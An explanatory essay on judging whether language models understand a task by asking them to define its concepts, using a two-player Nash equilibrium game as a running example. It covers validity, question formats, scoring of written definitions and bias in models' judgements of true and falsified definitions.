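# Testing whether a language model understands a task by asking it to define the task's concepts

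## What a definition test is and what its score is used to claim

A definition test is a set of questions about the meaning of the concepts that a task depends on. A large language model answers by writing definitions, picking the right ones from a list, or judging whether a given definition is correct. Evaluators then treat a high score as evidence that the model understands the task.

Such questions also appear in general benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point to an item in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who had never seen the term could hardly work it out from the question.

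Evaluators have decent reasons to ask for definitions. One is that it takes less work than testing whether a model can use the concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Seven models' definitions of 32 concepts came to 224 short texts, which the researchers marked themselves. Testing whether the same models could sort examples took 2,030 annotations, for which the researchers recruited economics PhD students to write game-theory cases and behavioural scientists to label Reddit posts. Errors in a definition are also easier to diagnose. A marker can see at once that "the outcome that is best for everyone" is a wrong account of a Nash equilibrium, and why, whereas a wrong answer to a game may come from a misunderstanding or from a slip in comparing two numbers. The format is also familiar to most people from school.

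A more technical reason to ask for definitions is to check whether a model has the background knowledge a task requires. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends testing such knowledge separately when a benchmark requires it but isn't meant to measure it, so that evaluators don't mistake ignorance for bad reasoning. Definition questions test this knowledge fairly well. A model that misunderstands what a best response is will probably fail at games for that reason, and the evaluator can learn where to look from its wrong definition.

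### The example: a game with two players

The target task is the one the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Here, it is to find the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of a small game. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right, each without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is Row's payoff and the second Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
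| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

The task depends on three concepts. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the other player does. A strictly dominant strategy gives a player a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. "Pure-strategy" means each player settles on one action instead of randomising between the two.

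Solving the game takes four comparisons. Row gets more from Up than from Down whether Column plays Left (2 versus 1) or Right (4 versus 3), so Up is a dominant strategy. Column gets more from Left if Row plays Up (2 versus 1) but more from Right if Row plays Down (3 versus 0), so Column has no dominant strategy. (Up, Left) is the only pure-strategy equilibrium because it is the only pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

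With these payoffs, wrong answers can reveal two misunderstandings. Someone who thinks an equilibrium is the outcome that suits both players best will answer (Down, Right), where each gets 3. That pair is not an equilibrium, because Row would switch to Up and get 4. Someone who thinks an equilibrium requires both players to have a dominant strategy will answer that the game has none.

### Four claims, and what each one needs

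Suppose a model defines all three concepts correctly. People use results like this to support at least four claims, listed in the table from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it means for the game |
|---|---|
| The model can state the definition | It gives a correct definition of a Nash equilibrium, however the evaluator words the question |
| It can apply the concept | It can tell that (Down, Right) is not an equilibrium, or change one payoff so that it becomes one |
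| It comprehends the task | It knows that it has to report every pair of actions from which neither player would move |
| It will do well on the task | It finds the equilibria of this table and of tables it has never seen |

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning that someone gives to a test score. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that it is a property of the interpretation, not of the questions. The same three definition questions can therefore have good validity for the claim that a model can state definitions and poor validity for the claim that it will solve games. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* adds that more ambitious claims need more support, which is the principle most relevant to the table. Benchmark builders often supply little support, and Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they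 reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

The score most directly supports the claim that the model can state definitions, but one correct answer to one wording is only a single sample, so the evaluator needs repeated answers and several phrasings of each question. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a 2024 experiment in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues asked six models whether one sentence followed from another, then paraphrased the second sentence and asked again. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions. Newer models may well be more consistent, and defining a term is a different task, but repeating and rephrasing the questions takes almost no effort.

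To show that a model can apply a concept it has defined, an evaluator needs use tasks, which require the model to classify, produce or edit an example. We often skip this step with people, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain that we can do so because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and will also write every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out the misunderstandings that people actually have. The same questions work for a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do, which has to be tested. The seven models in the study, released in 2024 and early 2025, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but used them much less reliably.

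Task comprehension means knowing what a task requires, which is different from being able to do it. Defining the task's concepts covers only part of that knowledge. A model could define a Nash equilibrium perfectly and still mistake the second number in each cell for the row player's payoff, or stop after finding one equilibrium in a game that has two. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "content validity" for whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure or only a part that is easy to measure. Testing task comprehension requires asking the model directly what counts as an answer, what the table represents, and when the search is finished.

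To support the claim that the model will do well, the evaluator has to run the target task on many games and check whether higher definition scores go with more correct solutions, which is the work that asking for definitions was meant to save. Even a strong correlation is not quite enough, because better models tend to be better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that if all benchmark scores rise and fall together, they give no grounds for distinguishing a specific ability from general benchmark performance. A simple control is to test definitions from an unrelated field, such as verse forms. If these predict success at finding equilibria just as well as the game-theory definitions do, then the game-theory definitions carry no special information about games.

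### Confounds

A confound is something other than understanding that raises or lowers the score. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements of the people who questioned it.

Messick divides such influences into irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty. His example of easiness is a sight-reading test in which some of the musicians have already practised the piece. Definition tests are very vulnerable to this. The definition of a Nash equilibrium, for example, appears in many textbooks and web pages, and a model may have memorised the sentence. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the score, as when a test of subject knowledge requires too much reading skill. For a language model, the difficulty may come from a rigid answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required one, and they advise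 testing the format separately and allowing retries. An incomplete answer key can also lower the score. Game theorists recognise a weak form of dominance, in which a strategy never gives a lower payoff than another and gives a higher one in at least one case. A marker whose key contains only the strict form will mark down a model that correctly defines the weak one.

Messick also warns of tests so narrow that they leave out important parts of the ability. Removing confounds does not fix this, because a definition test with varied wording, a fair answer key and no leaked answers would still contain no games.

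### Stating a rule and following it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), gave the standard argument that being able to state a rule is different from being able to follow it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. Ryle called the opponent's knowledge "knowing that" and the clever player's "knowing how".

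Ryle argues that a person can learn more truths and still be unable to apply them. He describes a pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and can recite it, but he still doesn't see the connection, and the teacher can go on adding truths forever without helping him. Likewise, an evaluator who thinks three definitions are thin evidence that a model can apply the concepts, and who adds ten more questions about the meaning of "payoff" or "strategy", will only collect more evidence of factual knowledge, which Ryle calls "knowing-that".

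It is also possible to do a task without being able to define its concepts. Ryle's sharp pupil argues well without having heard of formal logic, and a short computer program can check the four cells of a payoff table without being able to define anything. So a low definition score doesn't prove that a model will fail at the task.

Philosophers still dispute Ryle's conclusion. Intellectualists, whose replies take up much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a truth about a way to swim. Many of them add that the swimmer must know this truth in a practical form, which nobody gets just by watching others swim. An evaluator does not have to take sides, because even on this view a correct recitation does not show whether the knowledge is in practical form.

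Teachers have a more detailed version of the distinction in Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning objectives. According to *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002), Benjamin Bloom of the University of Chicago started it to save examiners work, by letting universities exchange exam questions that measured the same objective. The revised ranking starts with Remember, Understand and Apply and ends with Create. Iowa State University's *Revised Bloom's Taxonomy* puts recognising and recalling under Remember; giving examples, classifying and explaining under Understand; and executing a procedure under Apply.

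On this scale, reproducing a textbook definition of a Nash equilibrium counts as remembering, deciding whether (Down, Right) is an equilibrium counts as understanding, and solving a new payoff table counts as applying. A definition that the model composed rather than reproduced might count as explaining, but a grader can seldom tell from the text whether the model did so.

Krathwohl notes that the original taxonomy was based on the assumption that mastery of each level was a prerequisite for the next. Even if that is true, success at remembering would not show whether the higher levels had been mastered, although failure would be a sign of trouble there.

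### What "understanding" could mean

Much of the disagreement about definition tests comes from the word "understand", which has two main interpretations. On the behavioural one, understanding a concept means applying it correctly across its many uses. Mancoridis and colleagues work with this view, as did Arakelyan's team when they required a model's decisions to stay the same after a paraphrase. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who cannot be asked for a definition.

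The other view looks for understanding in a model's internal structure. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a version of it. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they draw on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes. They distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding, where one internal representation ties together the many guises of a thing. Researchers found such a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it the model announced that it was the bridge.
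- Understanding of the state of the world, where a model connects such representations into facts and keeps them up to date. A small model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello kept track of the whole board, and when researchers altered its internal record of a disc, it proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.
- Principled understanding, where a model finds the rule behind the facts. A small network trained on addition modulo 113 first memorised its examples and later developed a general method, in effect adding angles on a circle, that worked for sums it had never seen.

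A language model can keep using simpler methods after it learns better ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from verbatim memory to general procedures, that run in parallel and jointly produce the output. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the sum with separate calculations of its final digits. Researchers who studied how models handle syllogisms found a circuit that processed logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the premises are plausible could override it.

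The result in Beckmann and Queloz's survey that is most relevant to definition tests comes from Merullo and colleagues (2025), who removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text verbatim and answering questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer from a supplied text. A model may therefore produce a textbook definition using mechanisms partly separate from those it uses to work through a payoff table. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success in behaviour cannot show which kind of mechanism was responsible. A defender of the behavioural view can answer that internal structures count as understanding only because of what they enable a model to do, and Beckmann and Queloz themselves rely on experiments in which changing a representation changes the output.

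For the game, testers who take the behavioural view would need to give the model more tables, unfamiliar labels and differently posed questions until no plausible misreading fits all its answers. Those who take the structural view would need to find a representation of mutual best response that the model uses both to define an equilibrium and to find one. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

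## Choosing the concepts, writing the questions and scoring written definitions

Evaluators who cannot look inside a model must rely on its answers. How much they can learn depends on which concepts they ask about, how they word the questions and how they score the answers.

### Listing the concepts

The surest way to identify the concepts a task needs is to do the task by hand and note every term or convention that would change the answer if misread. For the two-player game, these are Nash equilibrium, best response and "pure-strategy", plus two conventions that no glossary would list: the first number in a cell belongs to Row, and a complete answer names every equilibrium. A model that gets best responses wrong will probably fail on some tables. Strict dominance matters less than it seems to, because it only shortens the search. A model that gets it wrong may still solve every table by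 comparing best responses cell by cell.

Nobody can do this for a whole field, so benchmark builders take their concepts from existing lists. For its mathematics benchmark, *LLMs Are Not Intelligent Thinkers* (2024) started from Wikipedia's lists of mathematics topics, settled on twelve areas, including game theory, and relied on standard textbooks for each. *CORE* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 236 concept texts from a single Chinese algebra textbook and translated them by hand, partly because models are less likely to have seen that material in English. Textbooks also supply a definition of each concept, which saves work later. But a textbook covers a field rather than a single task, so a chapter on equilibrium will also introduce mixed strategies, which a pure-strategy task never uses.

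A model can also list the concepts, most simply by being shown twenty sample questions and asked what a solver would have to know. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used a more thorough automated method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short label. They measured how strongly each feature responded to the questions in ten benchmarks and found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the ten benchmarks covered. The method also picked up many irrelevant features. One of the ten most active concerned English Premier League football, and another model judged only 4.9% to 34.5% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B relevant to any given benchmark. A person still has to prune such a list, keeping in mind that a concept can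 appear in a question without helping to answer it.

Mistakes in the list of concepts lead to mistakes in the conclusion. Suppose the game needs three concepts and a model gets one of them, best response, wrong. On the full list it scores 67%. If the evaluator forgets best response, the model scores 100%, and the test can't explain why it then fails at the game. If the evaluator includes best response but adds seven terms the game doesn't need, such as "zero-sum", and the model knows them all, it scores 90%. If the extra terms were obscure, a model that can solve the game could score 30%. Reporting the result for each concept and marking the essential ones avoids most of these problems, since an average gives "zero-sum" and "best response" equal weight.

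Each concept also needs a reference definition to mark the model's definition against, and it should come from the same source as the task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, asked models about passages containing terms that were given a special meaning elsewhere in the same document. Without the local definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions wrong when the term was an ordinary word with a local meaning, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words in their usual sense. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors, but the three kinds of word ranked the same. Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the synthetic questions from 70% to 97%. Supplying a definition that the model had written from general knowledge raised it only to 71%, because that definition corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct answers wrong.

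An evaluator who lets a model draft the answer key from memory runs the same risk, especially in game theory, where many ordinary words have special meanings.

### Four ways to ask

Most definition questions take one of four forms.

| Format | Guessing rate | What it demands besides the concept | Cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a definition | Near zero | Clear wording at the right level of detail | High: someone has to read every answer |
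| Name the term from its definition (the "reverse dictionary") | Near zero | Knowing the label | Low: match against a list of accepted names |
| Choose among near neighbours | 25% with four options | Comparing the options, whatever their order | Low, but good wrong options take time to write |
| Judge a given definition | 50% | Close reading, and no leaning towards "correct" | Very low, but each wrong definition needs care |

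A full set for Nash equilibrium might look like this, with a use task at the end:

1. "In game theory, what is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium? Answer in one or two sentences, without an example."
2. "In game theory, what is the name for a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'?" (Nash equilibrium.)
3. "Which of these defines a Nash equilibrium? (a) Each player's strategy gives that player the highest possible payoff against what the others are actually doing. (b) Each player's strategy gives a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. (c) No other outcome would help one player without hurting another. (d) No other outcome has a higher total payoff." (Option a.)
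4. "Is this a correct definition of a Nash equilibrium? A combination of strategies, one for each player, in which at least one player cannot gain by switching alone." (No. The evaluator also asks about a correct definition, in a separate question.)
5. "Change one payoff in the table so that (Down, Right) becomes a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium." (Lower Row's 4 to 3 or less, or raise Row's 3 to 4 or more.)

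The evaluator should put each question in a separate conversation, because the naming question contains the answer to the writing question.

The wrong options in the multiple-choice question are real concepts, and each gives a different result in the example game from the right answer, which selects (Up, Left). Option (b) selects no cells, because Column has no dominant strategy. Option (c), Pareto efficiency, selects (Up, Right) and (Down, Right), and option (d) selects only (Down, Right). The evaluator can therefore use a model's wrong choice to predict the specific mistake it will make in the game.

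Good near neighbours are hard to invent in large numbers. In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 529 pairs of frequent words, using pilot runs to select pairs that were close enough to confuse and easy enough to describe. They then had models play a party game in which four of six players hold one word, such as "football", and two hold its neighbour, such as "basketball". Each player describes their own word while trying to work out who holds the other. The researchers turned the descriptions from 500 games into 5,733 questions. In some, the model picks which word of the pair a description fits, so guessing gives the right answer half the time. In others, it picks which of four statements about a concept doesn't belong.

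Scores from different question formats are comparable only after correcting for guessing. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score with four options is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% then means that it can answer 60% of the questions without guessing, or 40% if the questions are yes-or-no. These figures tend to be too high because guessing is rarely random. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Options can also help in other ways. In *LLMs Are Not Intelligent Thinkers*, accuracy on mathematics questions fell by up to 24.2 percentage points when the models had to answer without options.

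The order of the options can also affect the score. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MathBench*, ask a four-option question four times, each time in a different order. Gao and colleagues did much the same with 1,110 algebra questions and counted a question as solved only if the model got the original and three reordered versions right. The score of Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model, fell from 74.3% to 45.9%. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence of shallow heuristics, but some of the fall comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 74.3% chance on each version would get all four right only about 30% of the time, whatever the cause of its errors. To show that reordering lowers the score, an evaluator would also need to ask each question four times in the same order and compare the results.

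A question that asks for a written definition has to make clear which sense of the word is meant. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked models to define queer slang, much of which also has everyday meanings ("bear", "tea"). Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 70% of the hand-checked answers and Llama 4 Scout in 64%. When the prompt named the domain and included an example sentence, these figures rose to 100% and 90%. Many of the earlier errors therefore occurred because the models didn't recognize which sense was meant. However, an example sentence can also reveal the definition. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both worked it out from the sentence. Naming only the domain, for example by starting the question with "In game theory", gives away much less.

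### Marking written definitions

Computational linguists have been scoring machine-written definitions for about a decade. In *Definition Modeling* (2016), Noraset, Liang and colleagues trained small networks to write a dictionary definition from a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents how the word is used, to see what information the embedding held. They noted that most dictionary definitions give a genus, the general class, and then the differentiae, which separate the thing from the rest of its class. For example, a fawn is a deer (genus) that is young (differentia). They sorted their model's mistakes by hand and labelled 30% of them under-specified, meaning that the definition was true of the word but also of many others.

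Later systems also wrote definitions that were too broad. *BLCU-ICALL at SemEval-2022 Task 1* (2022) reports this mistake in 23.5% of 200 definitions, and *Enriching Word Usage Graphs with Cluster Definitions* (2024) labels 41% of the faulty English ones "too broad", though that is only 15 definitions. Breadth became more of a problem as researchers put the definitions to uses that fail if one vague definition fits every sense. *Interpretable Word Sense Representations via Definition Generation* (Giulianelli, Luden and colleagues, 2023) uses them as readable labels for the senses of a word. *Definition generation for lexical semantic change detection* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Scherrer, 2024) compares the definitions that a model wrote for a word's uses in two periods to see whether its meaning had changed.

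Genus and differentiae also make a good rubric. The marker lists the conditions that any correct definition must contain, checks that together they exclude the near neighbours, and looks for each one in the answer. For a Nash equilibrium, three are enough:

- It is a combination of strategies, one for each player.
- No player would get a higher payoff from a different strategy.
- That comparison holds the other players' strategies fixed.

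An answer that lacks a condition is too broad. An answer can also contain all three and add something false, such as "and everyone gets the most they can", so the marker has to check for additions as well as omissions. *Towards Automated Lexicography* (Ide, Nohejl and colleagues, 2026) does this for dictionary entries with two scores: recall, the share of the reference's senses that the answer covers, and precision, the share of the answer's senses that the reference supports. It does not require the senses to match one to one, since good dictionaries divide meanings differently. For example, one learner's dictionary gives "money" a single definition and another gives it several. A marker should likewise accept the equivalent answers "each strategy is a best response to the others" and "nobody gains by switching alone". Circular answers, such as "when a game is in equilibrium", should get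 nothing. The five-point scale in *VCDM* (2020) gives them the lowest mark, along with completely wrong answers.

Two people should mark the definitions without seeing each other's marks, then measure their agreement. Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all the answers are right. If two raters mark 30 definitions and each fails two, with no overlap, they agree on 26 of the 30, or 87%. Two people who each failed two at random would agree on 88% of them on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from actual agreement and dividing by the largest value that difference could take. Here kappa is (0.87 − 0.88)/(1 − 0.88), which is slightly below zero, so the raters have shown no shared ability to spot a wrong definition.

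Even careful raters disagree considerably. Ide and colleagues had four native speakers score GPT-4o's definitions of about 100 Japanese words, with feedback after the first 15. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of items that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average over pairs of raters was 0.577, after they dropped the rater who agreed least with the rest. Dropping that rater is bound to raise the average, so 0.577 probably overstates human agreement a little. Ide and colleagues suggest screening raters against prepared answers, which seems better.

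Marking by hand is slow, so researchers have long used automatic measures. The older ones count shared words. BLEU counts the short runs of words in an answer that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its usual score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Newer measures compare embeddings. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference, the rubric and the answer, and returns reasons and a mark.

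Here is how the methods handle three answers to the writing question. The reference is a sentence from the task's textbook: "A combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone."

- In its own words: "Each person has picked an action, and nobody would get a higher payoff from a different one while the others stick to theirs."
- Too broad: "A combination of strategies, one for each player, in which at least one player cannot gain by switching alone."
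- Copied: the textbook sentence, word for word.

| Answer | Rubric | ROUGE-L | Embedding similarity (expected) | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its own words | 3 of 3, pass | 0.10 | Lowest of the three | Should pass it |
| Too broad | 2 of 3, fail | 0.83 | Near the maximum | Should fail it, but may overlook "at least one" |
| Copied | 3 of 3, pass | 1.00 | The maximum | Should pass it |

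The answer in its own words shares only "a" and "one" with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 2/40, or 0.10. The wrong answer shares 15 words and scores 2 × 15/36, or about 0.83, although by its definition (Up, Right) and (Down, Right) would be equilibria as well as (Up, Left). No method in the table distinguishes the copied answer from one that the model composed. That requires a different kind of test, such as one that masks words in the definition.

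I chose extreme answers, but real ones cause the same trouble.

 

Denitto and Savoldi shortened reference definitions while keeping their meaning. ROUGE-L fell from 0.627 for the longest versions to 0.386 for the shortest, while BERTScore fell only from 0.924 to 0.896. *The GEM Benchmark* (2021) warns that longer output can raise ROUGE scores.

BERTScore's steadiness makes it hard to tell right definitions from wrong ones. Llama 4 Scout's definitions of slang terms given alone averaged 0.85, and 64% of those in the hand-checked sample were right. Claude's definitions of terms given with the domain and a sentence averaged 0.86, and all of those in the sample were right. From the averages alone, an evaluator would conclude that the models did equally well.

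A measure's success on other kinds of text is a poor guide to how well it scores definitions. On shortened texts, *BERTScore* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.64 with human judgements of meaning for one variant of the measure, against 0.51 for ROUGE-L. For definitions in Belarusian, *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (2025) found BLEU and BERTScore less suitable for judging informativeness than chrF++, which counts shared runs of letters as well as words. This may be partly because Belarusian words change their endings a lot. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) added human and model scoring because surface similarity easily distorts scores on the standard measures.

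Model judges agree with human raters much more closely than BLEU or BERTScore does. In the study by Ide and colleagues, GPT-5.5 agreed with the human raters at a tau of 0.674, higher than the raters' agreement with one another, while the best versions of BLEU and BERTScore reached 0.312 and 0.329. The choice of judge also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.556 overall but only 0.256 on recall, the score that depends on noticing what an answer leaves out. Such omissions make a definition too broad. A judge's scores are also only as reliable as the reference definitions, and the human raters reported four faulty references among the 100 words.

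Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should compare its scores with human scores and add deliberately wrong definitions to the sample. If models define 94% of concepts correctly, as in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, 50 real answers will contain about three wrong ones, far too few to show whether the judge catches errors. Using judges from different model families is a further safeguard. Xu and colleagues used several to score the descriptions in their party game, and a human team reviewed the judgements and changed 3.1% of the scores.

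### How many concepts

A score of 180 out of 200 gives a much more precise estimate of a model's accuracy than a score of 9 out of 10, although both are 90%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples and high scores.

| Concepts | Interval if 90% are correct | Interval if all are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% to 98% | 72% to 100% |
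| 30 | 74% to 97% | 89% to 100% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 98% to 100% |

A model that gets a quarter of the field's concepts wrong can still score perfectly on a test of ten. If the test has 30 concepts, a model that scores 90% leads one that scores 80% by three concepts, and a different choice of concepts could easily reverse that lead.

These intervals treat the concepts as a random sample from a larger set. If the task needs only three concepts and the test covers all three, there is no larger set, and the remaining uncertainty comes from question wording and the model's variation between runs. Repeating and paraphrasing the questions reduces that uncertainty but doesn't add concepts, so asking about ten concepts twenty times each produces 200 answers about the same ten concepts.

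Errors on related concepts also tend to occur together. For example, a model that misunderstands best responses may well misunderstand equilibria. This makes the true interval wider than the one in the table. Wu and Xiao handle a similar problem by resampling whole contracts when they compute their intervals, instead of treating questions from the same contract as independent. An evaluator with several groups of related concepts can likewise resample whole groups.

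### Pairing each definition with a use

In a paired design, every definition question has a partner that requires the model to use the same concept. Suppose a model defines 24 of 30 concepts correctly and also uses 24 of 30 correctly. It could have got between 18 and 24 concepts right on both questions, so it may misuse up to a quarter of the concepts it defines correctly, or none of them. The evaluator can find out how many only by recording both results for each concept.

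Two early benchmarks tested both definitions and use, but did not pair them this closely. *LegalBench* (2022), the prototype of a benchmark written with help from legal professionals, had 50 questions about legal rules and separate tasks on applying rules such as the one against hearsay. The full version, *LegalBench* (2023), follows the steps of legal analysis taught to American lawyers, who learn to spot the issue, recall the rule, apply it and reach a conclusion. One recall question asks for the four requirements for certifying a class action. One conclusion question states that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods while the common law governs services and real estate, and asks which of them covers Alice's sale of her bike to Bob.

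GPT-4 averaged 59.2 out of 100 on recalling rules and 89.9 on reaching conclusions. These scores don't show that it could use rules it was unable to state, because the two sets of tasks cover different rules, the conclusion questions supply the rule in the prompt, and many of those questions have only two possible answers.

*LegalBench* gives more help with marking a use task that asks for an explanation. A law-trained marker scores correctness and analysis separately. An answer is correct but contains no analysis if it repeats the rule and names the right outcome without pointing out that a bike counts as goods. GPT-3.5 scored 58.5 for correctness and 44.2 for analysis, so a marker who checked only for errors would have given it too much credit for applying the rules.

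*MathBench* has 2,209 theory questions, on definitions, formulas and their consequences, and 1,500 application questions, mostly from school and university exams and competitions. Liu and colleagues tagged both kinds by topic, so an evaluator can compare theory and application scores within a topic such as quadratic equations. Models that did well on one kind generally did well on the other, but the gap between the two scores varied widely. At college level, GPT-4o scored 85.6 on theory and 54.0 on application, while Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 81.5 and 28.0. A wrong answer to an application question need not mean that the model misused the concept in the matching theory question, because a topic contains many concepts and a college exam question can involve a long calculation.

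Gao and colleagues came closer to true pairs. They had one model write five to eight multiple-choice questions for each of their 236 concept texts and another discard the poor ones, which left the 1,110 questions that they later reordered. Some questions written straight from a definition may only test the definition again. Gao and colleagues also took exercises that GPT-4o had got wrong for conceptual reasons and asked it to describe the concept involved, which it did correctly in most cases. For instance, it could state the rational root theorem but did not notice that a problem had swapped the numerator and the denominator. These cases show that a model can describe a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. To measure how common this is, an evaluator also has to ask about the concepts behind the exercises that the model got right.

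A good use task requires the concept and as little else as possible. Editing one payoff so that (Down, Right) becomes an equilibrium is a good example, because it takes two comparisons, a blind guess will rarely succeed, and a short program can check the answer. Two or three such tasks per concept help distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip.

It also helps to ask the use question again with the definition in the prompt, as *LegalBench* does with its rules. If the model still fails, not knowing the definition can't be the only reason. The strongest current models follow a supplied definition very reliably in simple cases. On 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning, Wu and Xiao found that GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time. A definition may not help much with harder material. When Liu and colleagues gave Qwen-72B-Chat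 the relevant textbook knowledge before 200 mathematics questions and let it reason step by step, its accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 33.4%.

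## Asking a model to judge definitions, and correcting for bias

Judging a given definition is the cheapest of the four question formats to score, because a short program can count the answers. The format also resembles work that people already give to language models, such as checking a glossary or marking definitions that another model wrote. (Asking a model to judge its own output is a different check, because it measures whether the model agrees with itself.)

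A model's verdict of "correct" depends both on how well it can tell good definitions from bad ones and on how readily it answers "correct". A program that rejects everything would score 100% on a set of wrong definitions and 0% on a set of right ones, with no knowledge of the subject. The test therefore needs both true definitions and falsified ones, which are true definitions altered to be wrong but still plausible.

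In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge 4,618 true definitions and 4,618 falsified ones. They expected the models to accept nearly all the true definitions, which had probably been in the training data, and to miss many of the falsified ones. Instead, the models were better at rejecting falsified definitions than at accepting true ones.

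### Building the falsified definitions

Ejaz and colleagues took 5,381 true definitions from *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. They tried to make each one false by deleting a phrase. This worked for 2,678. Where it failed, they swapped words, which worked for another 1,940. They dropped the remaining 763, many of which were too short for either method.

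A program parsed each definition to find a modifier to delete. It tried prepositional phrases first, then relative clauses, adjectives and appositives (nouns that rename another noun). It deleted only one phrase per definition, skipped definitions of fewer than five words, and discarded results that broke off mid-sentence. From the definition of "hyperparameter" it removed "of a neural network", which left "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained".

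For the swaps, the program replaced nouns of more than three letters and certain technical adjectives, such as "static". It chose replacements by comparing the embedding of each candidate, a list of numbers representing the word, with that of the original word. The comparison used cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. The researchers accepted values from 0.55 to 0.70, because most replacements below that range were obviously wrong and many above it were synonyms. They also exchanged some fixed pairs, such as "source" and "target", and kept a blacklist of bad replacements.

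The swaps did not always produce good English. One defined an ontology as a "logical structure of the relation used to describe a domain of aspects". Someone who had never heard of ontologies might well reject that definition, so catching a swap is weak evidence that a model knows the term.

### Five strict models and a lenient one

The researchers tested six configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two had reasoning switched on, which means the model works through the question before answering.

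| Model | Accepted true definitions | Rejected falsified definitions | Rejected deletions | Rejected swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
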